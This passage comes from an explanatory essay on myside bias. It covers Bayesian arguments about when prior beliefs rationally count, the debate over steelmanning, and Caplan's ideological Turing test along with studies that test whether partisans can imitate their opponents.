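Some evidence points the other way. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (Ban, Mahmud and Osman, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 57 Chinese students as they read arguments for and against the safety of genetically modified food. The students looked longer at the side they agreed with and wrote more arguments for it afterwards. Both biases were smaller among students who knew more about the subject, and scores on a questionnaire about the nature of scientific knowledge also predicted less bias. The study is small and can't show that knowledge caused the difference. It may have found a relationship because its questions were about one scientific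 topic rather than open-mindedness in general.

### When prior beliefs should count

All these studies treat less bias as better, which isn't obvious. The engineer's doubt about the perpetual motion machine was reasonable, and doubts on disputed questions can be reasonable too.

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a policy works. Half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are worthless and right only 50% of the time, and she can't tell which kind she is reading. A new study finds that the policy fails. Given her belief, a sound study would find this with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. The chance that the study is sound is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. If it had found that the policy works, the chance would have been 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. So she should rate a study that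 agrees with her as more likely to be sound.

She should still become less confident, dropping from 90% to about 79%. Someone who began at 60% should drop to about 39%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same study, yet their disagreement has grown from 30 to 40 percentage points. In *Is Myside Bias Irrational?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2021) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that people can rationally disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

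Levy was reviewing Stanovich's book *The Bias That Divides Us*. Stanovich accepts the argument when a prior belief rests on evidence, but when it is a conviction absorbed from a group, he advises starting from 50%. The confidence of the woman in the example would then fall to 30% after a single study. That would be sensible if her original 90% came from party loyalty, but a serious mistake if it came from twenty good studies.

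Levy doubts that people can separate the two kinds of belief cleanly, because even well-tested beliefs grow out of expectations that nobody chose on the basis of evidence. He also argues that other people's opinions are evidence. If you add up a column of numbers and get 945, and 28 schoolchildren each get 944, you should doubt your answer even if you are much better at arithmetic than they are. By the same reasoning, a voter who knows little about an issue may do well to adopt the view of politicians who share her values and have access to experts.

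Stanovich objects that parties bundle together unrelated issues and are unlikely to be right about all of them. Levy agrees, but says a voter doesn't know which issues her party has got wrong. He recognises that his comparison with the children is weaker where people copy one another. If 27 of the children copied from the 28th, their agreement is little more evidence than one answer, and many partisans take their views from the same few leaders.

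*Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, a conference poster by Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), offers some evidence that the bias can accompany good reasoning. Across three studies, people who scored high on intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking showed more myside bias, but they also judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that these people had already thought the issues through in light of their values.

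Both results could hold at once. Suppose two opposing arguments each deserve 8 out of 10. A reader who gives her own side 6 and the other side 5 has a gap of 1. A second reader who gives them 8 and 5 has a gap of 3, although her ratings are closer to the truth overall. But she still rates the opposing argument three points too low.

Even a well-founded prior belief doesn't justify becoming more confident after reading balanced evidence. If the woman in the earlier example reads one study on each side, the two should cancel out and leave her at exactly 90%, even though she rightly thinks the study that agrees with her is more likely to be sound. The students in the 1979 death-penalty study also read one study on each side. Their unequal ratings may have been reasonable, but if they really became more extreme, they were counting their prior beliefs twice.

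## Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Steelmanning means stating an opposing view at its strongest before answering it. The name comes from the straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's argument that is easier to attack than the real one.

### Three versions of one view

Suppose a council wants to replace the parking spaces on a shopping street with a cycle lane to reduce injuries, and the shopkeepers object. A supporter of the lane could describe their view in three ways:

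- **Weak version:** the shopkeepers dislike cyclists.
- **The shopkeepers' own version:** many customers come by car, and the shops will lose trade if those customers can't park.
- **Strongest version:** the same money would prevent more injuries if the council spent it on safer junctions.

No shopkeeper has mentioned junctions. The supporter may still learn a lot from the argument, and if the injury figures support it, she should probably change her mind about the lane. But if they don't, she would be wrong to conclude that she has answered the objections, because she hasn't dealt with the lost trade. She may also be surprised when the shopkeepers oppose a junction scheme that removes just as much parking.

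In *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey use the term "iron man fallacy" for improperly strengthening an opponent's argument.

People often credit steelmanning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who adapted a set of rules for criticism from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The first rule, quoted in The Marginalian (2014) from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*, is that a critic should restate her target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." But Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that the rule only requires a clear and fair restatement. The supporter of the cycle lane would follow it by describing the lost trade well, without mentioning junctions.

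Dennett and Rapoport also thought a fair restatement would make the critic more persuasive. Younis tested part of this idea in three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read dialogues in which two speakers argued for different charities. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it, or went straight to their own argument. On seven-point scales, participants rated speakers who misrepresented the other side about 0.4 points less trustworthy and 0.7 points less reasonable than speakers who restated it accurately. But accurate restatement earned no higher ratings than no restatement, and the second speaker's approach didn't affect which charity participants preferred. The participants were onlookers, though, while Dennett's advice is mainly about winning over the person whose view the critic restates.

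### The dispute among rationalist writers

Steelmanning is popular in the rationalist community, a loose group of people trying to reason better. Writers on its main forum, LessWrong, have discussed how to improve an opponent's argument since at least 2011. The case for doing so is largely selfish. Addison (2023) argues in *In favor of steelmanning* that other people know things he doesn't, and that he wants to take whatever is useful from them. Someone who only rebuts a critic's flawed argument misses any real mistake that a repaired version would expose.

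Some people steelman alone. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman* describes "steelman solitaire", in which a person writes the best argument for a view, then the best reply, then the best reply to that, and so on. The post recommends this from experience but doesn't test it.

Several prominent members of the community have turned against steelmanning. Rob Bensinger collected their objections in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). One of them, Holden Karnofsky, complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. Bensinger thinks that swapping someone's mistaken belief for a better one makes it harder to notice the mistake and to understand why the person acts as they do. He still considers steelmanning useful for brainstorming, but wants most arguments to start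 from what the other person really thinks.

A comment on *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* (2024) explains how a sincere attempt to steelman can go wrong when people have different values. If you favour a policy because it serves one value, you may assume your opponent's policy is a worse attempt to serve the same value. You then build the best argument for it on that assumption and refute it easily. The cycle-lane supporter did something similar when she turned an objection about trade into one about injuries.

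Another comment there describes an exercise by the philosopher Peter Boghossian. Two people who disagree each write down their best reason, and each then guesses what the other wrote. The guesses are usually wrong. Boghossian then asks whether the guess was a better reason than the real one, and the commenter can't remember anyone saying yes. This is only one viewer's recollection, and people may be reluctant to admit that an opponent has improved on their argument, but it suggests that steelmen are often weaker than their makers think.

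Zack Davis defended steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He is usually more interested in whether a claim is true than in who believes it, and he compares steelmanning to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with their own improvements. He also doesn't want critics to have to master his views before criticising them, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. When a reader asked how anyone could strengthen an idea they didn't understand, Davis agreed that a thoroughly confused person should say so instead. But he thinks people often understand an argument well enough to improve it without being able to argue like someone who believes it.

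Both sides have a point, because they describe different tasks. To decide whether to build the cycle lane, the council needs the best arguments against it, whoever thought of them, but to negotiate with the shopkeepers it needs to know what they care about.

However, Davis's defence doesn't solve a problem with using steelmanning to reduce myside bias. The person doing it decides which opposing argument is strongest, and her bias can affect that decision. She may sincerely pick an argument she already knows how to answer. Asking opponents to judge her version would provide an outside check.

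### Caplan's proposal

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a check on the website Econlib in June 2011. He was responding to an interview in which Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this but saw that it could be tested. His ideological Turing test adapts the original Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince a human judge that it is human. In Caplan's version, a person tries to convince people with an opposing view that she shares it.

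Caplan suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. If the readers couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the impostor about one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, because economists have to learn Krugman's views for their degrees but learn about libertarianism only in their spare time.

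Caplan called the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He added that the comparison had to be fair, matching intellectuals with other intellectuals and people with others in their field.

He also thought the test could help us judge the positions themselves. If people who learn to explain a position nearly always come to agree with it, he argued, it is more likely to be correct. This is doubtful, because people choose what to learn. Most people who can explain astrology in detail may well believe in it, but that could be because few sceptics bother to study it.

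### Smith's objections

The economist Noah Smith criticised the ideological Turing test in 2014 on his blog, Noahpinion, objecting mainly that people could pass by memorising answers. His example was Austrian economics, a school that starts from the axiom that humans act. Smith said he had no idea what the axiom meant, but he could copy a defence of it from a website, reword it a little, and perhaps sound more Austrian than a real believer who hadn't studied the website as closely.

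This would work if the judges asked questions with standard answers, but Caplan's judges have an hour and could ask how an Austrian economist would explain something that happened last week. To answer, Smith would have to apply the theory, which takes at least some understanding. His objection is much stronger against a written test without follow-up questions.

Smith also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a deliberately nonsensical paper into a cultural studies journal. One of Smith's readers replied that the editors said they had accepted the paper because its author was a physicist and would have rejected it from someone in the humanities. If so, Sokal passed as a friendly outsider, which is easier than passing as a cultural studies scholar.

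Smith also complained that nobody could realistically run the test, and that people mostly mention it to insult opponents or make them adopt the speaker's terms. The complaint about insults is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it doesn't count against the test itself. In response to the complaint about practicality, another reader pointed out that the writer Leah Libresco was already holding a yearly contest between Catholics and atheists. Researchers have since run simpler versions with hundreds of people, but they made the test practical by leaving out the live questioning.

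### Hawks and doves, Democrats and Republicans

Robyn Dawes and two colleagues ran a similar test in 1972, long before the idea had a name. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley. Students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) wrote statements they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then judged the statements attributed to their own side.

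Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. So the doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while the hawks described doves nearly as well as doves described themselves. Without the hawks' own statements as a baseline, the doves would have seemed much worse at describing hawks than they were.

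Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a larger American study in which both sides did well. In 2019, the researchers had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They randomly assigned the party each person wrote as, so about half were pretending, and offered a bonus for convincing most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned money for telling real ones from fake ones.

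The readers did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. The writers' predictions of how convincing they had been were unrelated to their results.

A statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the pretenders' statements differed from the genuine ones in ways that human readers missed. Short statements also give pretenders few chances to make a mistake. One reader of Experimental History observed that nobody could tell who had written the sentence "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph may not be very different. Smith's objection applies here, because a writer could pass by repeating a few familiar slogans.

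*The straw man effect* (2022), by the psychologist Mike Yeomans, was less encouraging. Supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act described the most common arguments on each side, and Yeomans used language-processing software to compare their imitations of the other side with that side's genuine arguments. People were poor at imitating their opponents, and those who knew more about politics were better at describing their own side but not the other. The imitations were less extreme than the real arguments, whereas the doves' imitations of hawks had been more extreme.

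The two modern studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, people had trouble telling real arguments from imitations, while software found differences. Whether partisans pass therefore depends partly on whether people or software judge them. Caplan's test uses human judges, so a caricature can pass if the other side's members don't notice anything wrong with it.

### Veganism, vaccines and Brexit

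In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) wanted a measure of open-mindedness that, unlike AOT questionnaires, didn't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on.

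Brand and colleagues used two criteria for passing, both judged by people who really held the imitated view:

- **Absolute criterion:** the rater agrees or strongly agrees with the argument (6 or 7).
- **Relative criterion:** the rating is at least as high as the average for genuine arguments on that side, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The table compares the imitations with genuine arguments for the same view.

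| Writers | View they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine arguments | Passed (absolute) | Passed (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
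| Leavers | Against Brexit | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | For Brexit | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

On the absolute criterion, vegans seem to understand their opponents far less well than their opponents understand them. But non-vegans gave even their own side's arguments an average rating of only 4.49. This rounds to 4, so a vegan's imitation passed the relative criterion if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Vegans gave genuine vegan arguments an average of 6, so non-vegans had to meet the same standard on both criteria.

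The average ratings are more informative than the pass rates. Vegans' imitations were rated almost exactly as highly as genuine arguments, and the largest gap, for vaccine opponents, was three quarters of a point. A pass rate of 54% is hard to judge, because many genuine arguments would also fall below a threshold set near their own average.

The researchers also made the test a little easier to pass by rewriting every argument in the first person and removing sarcasm and insults. One writer had called people who feared that a vaccine would make them magnetic "idiots", but the raters saw only the fear, stated as if it were the writer's own. Someone who knew what opponents say but couldn't describe them without contempt could therefore pass, even though she would have broken Dennett's rule.

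One of Caplan's readers had predicted that minorities would do better, since they hear the majority's views all the time. Brand and colleagues considered this plausible but found no evidence for it. People who often researched the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, weren't more likely to pass either.

Those who passed did think better of their opponents. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but on the relative criterion the figures were 58% and 56%. The large difference on the absolute criterion may mostly reflect which side people were on. With equal numbers of attempts from each side, the pass rates in the table imply that non-vegans produced about 69% of the passes on that criterion, and vegans about 70% of the failures. Many vegans object to eating animals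 on moral grounds, so they may be more likely to call their opponents immoral, however well they understand them. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant.

### Does understanding opponents reduce myside bias?

Someone can pass an ideological Turing test and still have a strong myside bias. Brand and colleagues told every participant to write three reasons for each side, which fixed the share of reasons for their own side at 50%. But myside bias shows in what people do when nobody asks them for the other side. Perkins's debating pupils, for instance, could argue either side but seldom argued both when they gave their own thoughts.

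The test also rewards typical arguments more than strong ones. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what an opponent might say rather than for good reasons. In the cycle-lane example, a supporter who wrote about lost trade would probably pass with the shopkeepers, while one who wrote about junctions might fail, even though the argument about junctions should worry her more. Passing shows that a supporter knows what her opponents think, but she could still give their arguments too little weight.

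None of these studies tested whether practice at steelmanning or at passing the test makes people less biased. Brand and colleagues suggest using their test to measure whether training in perspective-taking works, but they didn't train anyone. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some people to write the strongest opposing case, others to restate it until an opponent accepted it, and others to do an unrelated task. They could then ask everyone to rate new evidence and list their own thoughts on a different issue, without reminding them to consider the other side.
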